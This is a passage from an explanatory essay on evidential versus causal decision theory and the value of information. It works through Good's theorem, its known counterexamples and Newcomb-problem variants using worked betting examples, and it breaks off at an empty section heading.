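# Research and deliberation as actions in evidential and causal decision theory

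## Choosing whether to find out more before choosing

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose, given what they believe and want. Textbook problems usually start from a fixed list of options, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. In practice, a person can nearly always do something else first, such as look something up, try something out, or think for longer. This step can be added to the list as another option with its own expected value, but whether that works is a difficult question. The two main versions of decision theory, evidential and causal, disagree in some cases about the value of gathering information, and thinking for longer raises a difficulty for both.

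In an example from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, a person can bet $1 on a horse, Red Rum, and will make a $1 profit if it wins. Before deciding, the bettor can listen to a free tip, which will predict either a win or a loss. We can extend the example by supposing that the bettor already knows the horse's record, the state of the ground and the form of the other runners, but has never used them together to work out the odds. The bettor can then decide now, hear the tip first, or work out the odds first.

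Hearing the tip is observation, meaning that the bettor learns about something that is already the case. Red Rum is fit or unfit, and the tipster has a view about it, whether or not the bettor listens.

In an experiment, an agent makes something happen in order to see the result. An owner who gallops the horse flat out on the morning of the race will learn how fast it is, but may also tire it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the extreme case, a joke from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Experiment and observation aren't sharply distinct, since even asking a nervous jockey how he feels might unnerve him. Decision theorists often use "experiment" for any test, assuming that the test doesn't change the relevant facts.

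Calculation is different again, because it brings in no new information from outside. The bettor with the pencil is working out what follows from what they already believe. Schwarz's *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* gives the example of a fork in the road, where one can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate. All three seem to be real options. But the standard theory describes an ideal chooser who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and who would therefore have no reason to calculate.

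### Credences and payoffs

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. It doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases. Ahmed points out in *Evidential Decision Theory* that before the 2011 Melbourne Cup, the horse Red Cadeaux had never run in that race or against its rival Dunaden, so there was no obvious class of similar events to count. A bettor could still be 75% confident that Red Cadeaux would win.

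The bettor's problem, without the tip, looks like this:

| | Red Rum wins | Red Rum does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $1 | +1 | −1 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 |

The rows are the acts, and the columns are the states, which are the ways the world might be that bear on the outcome. Exactly one state is true. Each cell holds the utility of an outcome, which measures how much the bettor values it. For simplicity, we assume that the bettor values each extra dollar as much as the last, so the utilities here are dollar amounts.

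The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by a probability. Suppose the bettor has credence 0.4 that Red Rum will win. Then betting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, and not betting has an expected utility of 0. A bettor who maximizes expected utility will therefore keep the dollar. With these payoffs, betting is worthwhile only if the bettor's credence in a win is above one half.

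Taking the tip into account requires conditional probability. The probability of a win given a forecast of a win, written Pr(win | forecast), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the forecast. Suppose the bettor thinks it 50% likely that the tipster will forecast a win, and 35% likely that the tipster will do so and the horse will win. Then Pr(win | forecast) is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. The remaining 5% of the bettor's credence in a win falls on cases where the tipster forecasts a loss, so the probability of a win given a forecast of a loss is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

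A bettor who updates by conditional probability adopts these figures when the news arrives, moving from 0.4 to 0.7 after a favourable forecast and to 0.1 after an unfavourable one. This makes sense even if the tipster is not especially good, as long as the bettor has some opinion about how good the tipster is.

### The evidential and the causal rule

Betting on Red Rum doesn't affect how well he runs, so it's clear which probabilities belong in the average. In other cases it is less clear. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a fixed state when studying makes it more likely.

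One repair is to let the probabilities of the outcomes vary with the act. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The textbook assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study and −2 to failing without study. The expected utility of studying is then 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. So she should study, as everyone agrees.

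The disagreement concerns symptomatic acts, which are evidence for a state they do nothing to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no influence on the second.

Let A be an act, let the Ks be the possible states of everything that lies outside the act's influence, and let u(A, K) be the utility of doing A when K is the case. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by how good the world would probably be given the news that the act is done:

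V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(A, K)

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it can be expected to bring about, and ignores what it merely indicates:

U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

Both formulas sum over all the Ks. They differ only in that the evidential formula weights each state by its probability given the act, while the causal formula weights it by its unconditional probability. The causal formula follows the form the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981, and Skyrms's version is equivalent.

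The causal formula does count the good that studying does. The Ks cover only things the student can't influence, such as how hard the examiners have made the paper, so whether she passes is not one of them. Her chance of passing enters through u(A, K), which averages the values of passing and failing, weighted by how likely each is if she studies and K holds. Both theories therefore take account of an act's effects, but EDT also counts what the act indicates about things it can't affect.

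Statisticians make the same distinction between conditioning and intervening. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the evidential chooser as someone who compares average utility among the people who actually perform each act. The causal chooser compares the averages that would result if an intervention set the act without changing its causes. If a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, smokers will have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking is harmless, and only the evidential comparison includes that difference.

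When the act gives no evidence about the Ks, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) for every K, so the two formulas give the same number. This is the usual case, and it includes the bettor's situation with Red Rum.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the formulas give different results is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box or take both. Some time earlier, a predictor examined the person and forecast their choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that they would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that they would take both. The person knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice people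 make.

For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So the evidential theorist takes one box. In CDT, the contents of the opaque box are a state that the act can't influence, and the outcomes are weighted by the person's credence, p, that the million is there. The expected value of taking one box is then $1,000,000p, and that of taking both is $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal theorist takes both.

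The conflict does not depend on the predictor being 99% accurate. With these sums of money, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) emphasises this, arguing that a moderately accurate predictor could exist today, using ordinary statistical patterns, whereas near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. The person deliberating could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation, so their choice might cause the prediction. The plain form of the problem excludes this possibility by stipulating that the prediction is in the past and nothing the person does now affects it.

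Neal also makes explicit what most statements of Newcomb's problem leave implicit, that the person has ample time to think, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has filled the boxes. If the thinking came earlier, it might influence the prediction, and the conflict between the two rules could disappear. Anything the person notices while thinking, such as a first inclination towards one box, also should not change their estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right given each choice. Newcomb's problem is therefore already about someone who has time to deliberate, though it is usually stated with only the two final acts as options.

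One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that the million is either in the box or not, and that turning down the $1,000 can't change this. Neal sides with two-boxers for any predictor that could exist now, Ahmed defends EDT, and there is still no consensus after 57 years.

### First look or not, then act

Adding the option of research to a decision gives it two stages. The person first decides whether to look, test or calculate, and then chooses among the original acts. They make the second choice with their old credences unless they did the research, in which case they use new credences that they couldn't have known at the first stage.

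To work out the value of looking, a person considers what they would choose after each possible result and how good that choice would then seem, and averages over the results. If the bettor hears a favourable forecast, their credence in a win rises to 0.7, betting has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and they bet. If the forecast is unfavourable, their credence drops to 0.1 and they keep the dollar, which is worth 0. Each forecast has probability 0.5, so listening is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, compared with 0 for the best choice without listening.

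The difference of 0.2 is the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus that of choosing now. This is only an expected gain. The tipster may forecast a win, and the bettor may then lose a dollar they would otherwise have kept. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, on certain assumptions, free information never has a negative value in this sense.

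The calculation was based on the assumption that choosing to listen to a tip is no evidence about the horse, so the weights could be either evidential or causal. But the decision to look can be evidence of something it does not cause, just as taking one box can. Skyrms describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the person may peek into the opaque box before choosing, and the two theories can disagree about whether to peek.

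It also assumed that listening costs nothing. If the tipster charges 5 cents, every outcome of listening is worse by 0.05, so the value of listening falls to 0.15. If the charge is more than 20 cents, the bettor does better to walk away. Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it also takes no time and loses no opportunities. A bettor who does the sums pays nobody, but spends half an hour on them and may find that the betting has closed. Schwarz models this kind of cost by supposing that going left after a calculation leads to the same outcomes as going left at once, except that each is slightly worse.

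The first stage raises two questions. One is how much looking, testing or calculating is worth under the evidential rule and under the causal rule, and where the two values differ. The other is whether the effort involved counts as a consequence of the step, so that the chooser should subtract it from the benefit as the bettor subtracts the tipster's fee.

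## The view that free information is always worth having

If gathering information before choosing is itself an act with an expected utility, an agent needs no separate rule for when to do it. Good's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, maximizing expected utility already favours accepting free information whenever it might change the choice.

The theorem answers a question that the economist John Maynard Keynes raised in 1921 and called "highly perplexing": should we prefer to act on a probability that rests on more knowledge? Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between a claim and evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given only the name of its jockey is as correct as its probability given everything the bettor knows, so it is unclear why the bettor should not use the first. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, answered the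 question in two manuscript pages that he wrote in the 1920s and never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes another early answer, which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. The statistician L. J. Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good gave the best-known proof in a three-page note in 1967.

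Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should use all the evidence we already have. According to Torsell, Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so a theorem about gathering new evidence applies to it too. A bettor deciding whether to open a form book on the shelf is in the same position as one deciding whether to listen to a tipster.

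Savage thought the result almost obvious, because a person who has looked "is free to ignore the observation" and do what they would have done anyway (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Looking therefore seems to add options without taking any away. Many of the exceptions below are cases where the person can't ignore what they have learned, or can foresee that they won't.

### The tip as a row in the table

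Suppose that Red Rum's tipster forecasts a win half the time, and that the horse wins with probability 0.8 after such a forecast and 0.3 otherwise. The bettor's credence in a win is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and a $1 bet at even money is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Ahmed and Salow set out this kind of problem with listening as a third act:

| | Forecast win, wins (0.40) | Forecast win, loses (0.10) | Forecast loss, wins (0.15) | Forecast loss, loses (0.35) | Expected utility |
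|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet now | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listen, then choose | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last row depends on a prediction about what the bettor will do. After a favourable forecast, betting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they bet. After an unfavourable one, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so they don't.

The value of information is therefore 0.20. All of it comes from the half of cases in which the tip prevents a bet with an expected utility of −0.4. There is also a 15% chance that the tip will do harm by stopping the bettor from backing a winner. Even certain knowledge of the result would raise the expected utility only to 0.55, so no tip about this race could be worth more than 45 cents.

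### Why the value is never negative

The general proof follows the same pattern. Let the Es be the possible answers to the question that the person might look into, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of act A given answer E:

EU(A | E) = Σ Pr(K | E) × u(A, K)

A person who chooses now has to pick one act, whatever the answer would have been. The probability of each state K is the average of its probabilities given the various answers, so the expected utility of an act is also the average of its expected utilities given those answers. The best the person can do is the maximum of these averages:

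Choosing now = max over A of [Σ Pr(E) × EU(A | E)]

A person who learns the answer first can pick a different act for each answer. If the answer is E, they get the largest value of EU(A | E). Before they know the answer, the prospect is worth the average of these maxima:

Choosing after learning = Σ Pr(E) × [max over A of EU(A | E)]

To compare the two, let A* be the act that the person would choose now. Given any answer, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still available. Since this holds for every term in the sum, the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. (Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* accidentally states this inequality the wrong way round.) The two are equal only if A* remains one of the best acts whatever the answer. With Red Rum, A* is betting, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.10. Learning the answer first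 allows the bettor to replace the −0.4 with 0.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income after tax. It could apply a single tax regime to the whole country, or choose for each State the regime that maximizes its after-tax income. The second policy does at least as well in each State, so it does at least as well overall.

Ramsey reached the same conclusion from a graph. He plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the person's credence in some proposition. For Red Rum, the graph is flat at 0 until the credence in a win reaches one half, and then slopes upwards. Such a graph is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The tip will move the bettor's credence from 0.55 to either 0.3 or 0.8, where the heights of the graph are 0 and 0.6. The midpoint of the line between these two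 points has a height of 0.30, while the graph's height at 0.55 is only 0.10. The difference, 0.20, is the value of the tip. Economists still use this argument. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, derives the non-negative value of information from the convexity of the same function.

Good's mathematics is not in dispute. The disputes are about whether his assumptions hold when people actually decide whether to look.

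### Looking that changes the outcome

Good's theorem applies only if looking changes nothing that matters to the choice except the person's beliefs. The same acts must be available after the look as before, with the same results. Costello violated this assumption when he lit his match to make sure it was dry, because he could not light it again.

Sometimes information changes the person who receives it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the crime novel for its suspense, but could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain. Suppose the crime novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. The reader gets 10 without the summary, but would switch to the biography and get only 6 after reading it. They are therefore right to avoid the summary, even though it costs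 no money and takes almost no time to read.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, would not count this information as free. They call information free only if each outcome has the same utility whether or not the person learns it, so information can fail to be free even when it involves no fee or delay. This restriction is sensible and doesn't make the theorem trivial, since it leaves open whether learning improves the choice among those outcomes.

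Schwarz also finds a problem with how the proof represents learning. The reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, and hardly at all on who it is. So the probability that the novel will be enjoyable, given that the butler did it, is still high. That probability is low once the reader has read the summary, because they have learned both that the butler did it and that they now know this. Conditionalizing on the first alone gives the wrong result. If we add the second to each possible answer, the answers no longer cover every possibility, because they leave out the case where the reader hasn't found out.

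### Experiments that create their own results

Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, points out a further limit. Suppose you can bet on the next toss of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. A friend might offer to tell you how the previous toss landed, or to toss the coin an extra time and tell you the result. The two offers seem equally useful, since hearing that the coin landed heads would raise your credence that it is double-headed from 1/2 to 2/3 in either case.

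Good's theorem covers the first offer but doesn't directly cover the second. Good calculated the value of choosing now by averaging over the possible results, and if someone declines the extra toss, it has no result.

Any extension of this view to experiments has to exclude harmful ones. Pruss's example is a bet that a car has more than 10 gallons of petrol in its tank. Starting the engine gives a reading on the gauge but also burns petrol, which could reduce the value of the bet by more than the reading is worth.

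Pruss shows that it would be too strict to require each wager to have the same expected utility whether or not the experiment takes place, because this would exclude even looking at a coin that has already landed. People who bet on heads without looking win half the time, while people who look and then bet on heads nearly always win, because they have seen heads. Comparing the expected utilities separately for each result solves this problem for a coin that has landed, but not for a toss that never happens.

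Pruss instead separates performing the experiment from learning its result, and proposes three conditions:

- Each wager has the same expected utility if the experiment takes place and the person doesn't learn the result as it has if there is no experiment.
- Given any particular result, each wager has the same expected utility whether or not the person learns that result.
- Each result is equally probable whether or not the person learns it.

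By the first condition, skipping the experiment is worth the same as performing it without learning the result. Given the other two conditions, Good's theorem shows that learning the result is at least as good as not learning it. So performing the experiment and learning the result is at least as good as skipping it.

This argument depends on an intermediate option, where the experiment happens but the person doesn't learn the result. Pruss notes that this may be impossible. If observation makes a quantum system take on a definite state, nobody can perform that experiment without observing it. He would bet at even odds that this gap in the argument is merely technical, but he doesn't fill it.

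His guess has some support. Skyrms starts his version of the proof from states that are already in place, such as the coin being double-headed, and uses the probability of each result given each state. If the experiment doesn't change the probabilities of these states, or what the wagers are worth in them, the average-of-maxima argument works without the intermediate option. This is enough for the double-headed coin, though perhaps not for every experiment.

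### Doubts about one's future self

The last row of the Red Rum table depends on the assumption that the bettor will respond sensibly to the forecast. Skyrms observes that the person has to be certain of this, and describes two people who aren't. One is a prisoner who expects their captor to implant a brain worm that will make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe. The other is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

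In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that most of us are in a milder version of the same position. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence, for example by ignoring how rare something is or by expecting a run of heads to end. Someone who knows this should have some credence that they will make such a mistake, even if they never do.

Neth's character Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is −$0.50 and she prefers not to bet. Before deciding, she can see the first toss. If she updates correctly, seeing it won't change her decision. But she gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case she would become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then make a bet that she now considers bad. Looking therefore has an expected value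 of −ε/2 dollars for Ann, so she should refuse to look.

In this example the first toss is irrelevant, but Neth has another in which it is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. She can make a moderate bet, which wins or loses $1, or a reckless one, which wins $2 or loses $10. After one toss, a moderate bet on the side that came up is worth 1/3 and a reckless one −2. Ann overreacts with probability ε and chooses the reckless bet; otherwise she updates correctly and chooses the moderate one. (Neth supposes that overreacting makes her 90% confident, but at 90% the two bets tie, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) Looking is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7.

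Neth also proves two general results, assuming that the person's mistakes don't correlate with which act is best. First, if there is any chance that a person will fail to update correctly, there is some set of options for which they should refuse free information. Second, doubting that one will update correctly never makes information more valuable. Neth suggests that the risk of updating incorrectly explains some sensible habits, such as marking essays without knowing the students' names or not checking one's investments every day.

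This is a serious objection to the claim that rational people always accept free information. It applies even if Good's theorem is only about ideal reasoners, because a person can reason perfectly now and still be unsure that they will go on doing so. However, it doesn't count against treating inquiry as an act. Ann is a sophisticated chooser, which means she predicts what she will later prefer and plans around it. She calculates the expected utility of looking in the usual way, including her possible mistakes, and gets a negative number. How often this happens depends on how large the doubts are. In the second example, looking is still worth 0.10 with a 10% chance of overreacting.

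### Glances that mislead

Good assumed that a person who looks will learn exactly one answer from a set of mutually exclusive answers. Ahmed and Salow challenge this with a clock that has a single hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance reveals the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, they learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two pieces of evidence are different, but both can be true at once, so they aren't mutually exclusive answers.

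Now suppose the person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. Without looking, they give odd and even a probability of one half each, so they buy neither ticket. If they glance at the clock when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions they can't rule out are even, so they become two-thirds confident of even. The ticket on even now seems worth 67 cents, so they buy it and lose. If the hand is at an even number, they buy the ticket on odd and lose again. Anyone who understands the set-up can predict that looking will cost the person 60 cents.

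A glance always favours the wrong answer, but they cannot correct for this because they do not know exactly which evidence they have received. If they knew that it was exactly "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53, and a glance is not precise enough to tell them that.

One could reply that people always know what their evidence is, or that a glance would leave most of their credence on the central position. Someone who gave 0.8 to 53 and 0.1 to each neighbour would buy the right ticket. Ahmed and Salow answer that the problem returns, at suitable ticket prices, whenever each neighbour gets more than a quarter of the credence. Such credences would be reasonable for someone who had tested their guesses and found them right a third of the time and never off by more than one.

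They don't insist that human vision works this way, but they argue that Good's theorem, which was supposed to be a platitude, now depends on a debatable claim about perception. They think the safer advice is to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question, which looking doesn't always achieve.

The example doesn't show that all imprecise evidence is dangerous. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that extends the theorem to observations that only make some possibilities more likely. Skyrms then extends it further, even to pure thought, but he requires that the person regard the coming change in their beliefs as genuine learning. The clock fails this test badly, because if a glance will leave the person two-thirds confident that the number is even, the number is certainly odd.

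### Risk, vague credences and other people

The theorem also depends on maximizing expected utility, which some people reject because it leaves no room for a certain kind of caution. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known pair of choices that brings this out. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
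| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but prefer the certain million of Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both gambles in a pair have the same prize.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, the choice makes no difference. If it isn't, the last column drops out and the two choices become identical, so the person must choose the same way in both. In at least one of them, the person will then be willing to take the gamble they originally rejected. Ahmed and Salow conclude that in at least one of the choices, this person should prefer not to know. In their tax analogy, the person is like a government that also cares about equality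 between citizens. For such a government, choosing the best regime for each State separately may produce a worse result for the whole country.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against Good's theorem or against the Allais preferences. Ahmed and Salow point out that a little evidence can move a person's credence further from the truth as well as closer to it. Someone entitled to give extra weight to risks might reasonably give extra weight to that one, and so refuse free information. This is a reply to the argument that the preferences must be irrational because refusing free information is absurd.

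Good's proof also assumes that each credence is a single number. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, each holding ten marbles, with ten black and ten white marbles between them in unknown proportions. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. A person who does not know which urn was selected can still be sure that the probability of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. If they learn which urn it was, their credence in black spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain only black marbles or none, and the value of the bet spreads over the range from −1 to 3. If they follow the cautious rule of choosing the act with the best worst-case expected utility, they will now refuse the bet and get 0. They would therefore pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

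The result depends heavily on the cautious rule. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule for imprecise credences and prove it never requires a person to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to.

Information can also harm someone because of how other people react to their having it. Wheeler presents a game by the economist Martin Osborne, whose players we can call Alice and Bob. There are two equally likely states. Bob can choose a steady move or one of two gambles, each of which gives him a high payoff in one state and nothing in the other. If neither player knows the state, Bob's best move is the steady one, Alice cooperates, and each gets 2. If Bob learns the state and Alice knows that he has, she expects him to take the winning gamble, which would leave her with nothing if she cooperated. Bob could ignore what he knows, but Alice has no reason to expect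 him to, so she chooses a move that guarantees her 1, and Bob gets at most 1.5.

### The decision to look as evidence

The most important assumption for the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is that the decision to look is not evidence about the states. Good worked within Savage's theory, where a person uses the same probabilities for the states whichever act they are considering, so the same Pr(E) appears on both sides of his inequality. If the probability of each answer given that the person looks differs from its probability given that they don't, the inequality can fail. A person who looks will still choose the best act for each answer, but worse answers may be more probable given that they look.

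Suppose that bettors mostly want to hear a tip when they have half-noticed that their horse looks unwell. The probability of a favourable forecast, given that the bettor decides to listen, might then be only 0.1, although the forecasts are as accurate as before. At that probability, listening is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.06, while betting straight away is worth at least 0.10. At the original probability of 0.5, listening is worth 0.30. Listening doesn't affect the horse, so evidential and causal decision theory can disagree about which probability to use.

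## The evidential view: deciding to look is itself news

An evidential chooser uses the probability of each answer given that they look. The bettor who wants a tip because the horse looks unwell should therefore bet without hearing the tip.

EDT needs no extra machinery to count looking as an act. The best-known version of the theory comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. Each proposition has a value, which is how good the person would expect the world to be on learning that it is true. "I listen to the tip" has a value in the same way as "I bet on Red Rum" does. To calculate it, the person divides the proposition up by the answers, E, that they might get:

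V(look) = Σ Pr(E | look) × V(look & E)

V(look & E) depends on what the person would do after learning E. Pr(E | look) reflects anything the decision to look indicates about the answer. As Skyrms notes, Jeffrey wanted to keep causal notions out of decision theory, so his theory cannot discount what an act merely indicates.

### A free look inside the opaque box

Skyrms illustrates the consequences with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Before the person chooses between one box and both, the experimenter offers them a free look inside the opaque box and warns them that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate, both for people who look and for people who decline.

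At the final choice, if the person has looked and seen the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If they have seen an empty box, taking one is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 either way, so EDT agrees with CDT here. The person's choice was evidence about the contents only while they were unsure of them, so once they have seen the million, taking both boxes does not make it any less likely to be there.

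An evidential chooser can therefore foresee that they will take both boxes if they look, whatever they see. The predictor has probably foreseen this too and left the opaque box empty, so looking and then taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Declining to look leaves the person with the ordinary Newcomb problem, where an evidential chooser takes one box and expects $990,000. They would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. They would still prefer not to look if the predictor were much less accurate. Skyrms assumes only that the accuracy is above 60%, and even at 60%, declining is worth $600,000 and looking is worth $401,000.

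Skyrms credits the discovery that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory to a 1980 paper by Adams and Rosenkrantz, *Applying the Jeffrey Decision Model to Rational Betting and Information Acquisition*, and to his own 1982 work.

Deciding to look is evidence that the box is empty, and this outweighs the $1,000 that looking adds by improving the final choice. If the million were just as probable when the person looks as when they decline and take one box, looking would be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than declining.

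Looking could instead be evidence that the box is full. If q is the probability of the million given that the person looks, looking is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so an evidential chooser will look whenever q is above 0.989. If the predictor liked curious people and filled the box for 99.5% of those who looked, looking would be worth $996,000, so EDT has no general bias against information.

### When Good's theorem holds for EDT

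*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* derives two conditions under which free information never has a negative value for an evidential chooser. Let N be choosing now, L looking first, A any of the final acts, E any answer and O any outcome. The conditions are:

- **Equal answers:** Pr(E | N & A) = Pr(E | L), for every A and E. Each answer is as probable given that the person looks as it is given that they choose now and pick any particular act.
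- **Equal outcomes:** Pr(O | N & A & E) = Pr(O | L & A & E), for every O, A and E. Once we fix the answer and the final act, each outcome is as probable with the look as without it.

The proof also assumes that the person will update and choose rationally, and that the possible answers are mutually exclusive. It then compares these two quantities:

Choosing now = max over A of [Σ Pr(E | N & A) × V(N & A & E)]

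Looking first = Σ Pr(E | L) × [max over A of V(L & A & E)]

If each answer is equally probable whether or not the agent looks, the two sums have the same weights. If the outcomes are also equally probable either way, the weights multiply the same values. We are then comparing the maximum of some averages with the average of the maxima, as in Good's proof.

The free look satisfies the condition of equal outcomes, because the contents of the opaque box and the person's choice together fix how much money they get. It breaks the condition of equal answers:

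| Course of action | Probability that the million is there |
|---|---|
| Decline, take one box | 0.99 |
| Decline, take both boxes | 0.01 |
| Look | 0.01 |

The condition requires all three figures to be the same. The two figures for people who decline differ, so the condition fails however the predictor treats people who look. Looking isn't always a mistake when the condition fails, because the conditions are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. For example, the predictor who likes curious people also breaks the condition, yet EDT favours looking in that case.

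Describing the states as "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate" does not rescue the theorem. These states have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whatever the person does, but as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out, the proof also uses a single probability that the box is full, and that probability depends on what the person expects to do. Someone convinced that they will decline to look and take one box is almost certain that the box is full. Good's formula would then give looking a value of nearly $1,001,000, although people who look nearly always find an empty box.

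The condition of equal answers can fail even without a predictor. It fails for the bettor with the unwell horse, unless they have noticed why they want the tip and so already have the evidence that wanting it provides. If a bettor's interest in the tip is not evidence about the horse, both conditions hold, and EDT gives the tip the same positive value as Good did. Most everyday research is probably like this.

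### The charge of managing the news

Paying $979,000 not to see what is in the opaque box looks absurd, because the contents are already settled. In 1981, David Lewis accused EDT of encouraging people to manage the news irrationally, and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". He was discussing the ordinary Newcomb problem, but his description seems to fit the free look even better, because here the person pays not to look.

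Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turns this complaint into a principle. Suppose a friend with the same initial beliefs and values as you learns something they aren't allowed to pass on, so they can only advise you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely follow their advice, and that you should follow your future self's advice too, if your future self differs from you only in having more information. So the value you now give an act should equal the average of the values you expect to give it after learning more.

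An evidential chooser can violate this principle. Arntzenius describes a smaller Newcomb problem, where one box contains $1 for certain and the other contains $10 or nothing, depending on what a 90% reliable predictor forecast. For Mary, who follows EDT, taking only the uncertain box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. She types her choice into a computer, and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads her instruction. Whatever she sees, an instruction to take both would now be worth $1 more to her than an instruction to take one. She knew this would happen when she typed. (Arntzenius supposes that she doesn't fully trust her memory of what she typed, so both instructions remain possible for her.)

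This happens because of how conditional probabilities change. If a person updates properly, the average of their possible future credences in a claim equals their present credence in it, but this isn't generally true of their credence in a claim given an act. Suppose Mary starts out 50% confident that she will take one box, so her credence that the $10 is there is also 50%. After she sees the contents, taking one box will be worth 10 or 0 to her, and taking both will be worth 11 or 1. The average is 5 for one box and 6 for both, whereas the present values are 9 and 2.

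In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz describes a related argument for taking both boxes. You know that if you had certain information about the opaque box, you would rationally prefer to take both, and this seems to be a reason to prefer it now. Defenders of EDT can answer that advice from an imaginary friend who has this information is right for someone who also has it. For anyone else, following the advice is still a sign that the box is empty. This answer is consistent, but it requires giving up the natural idea that you should always follow the advice of a better-informed person who shares your values.

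### Whether people who decline do better

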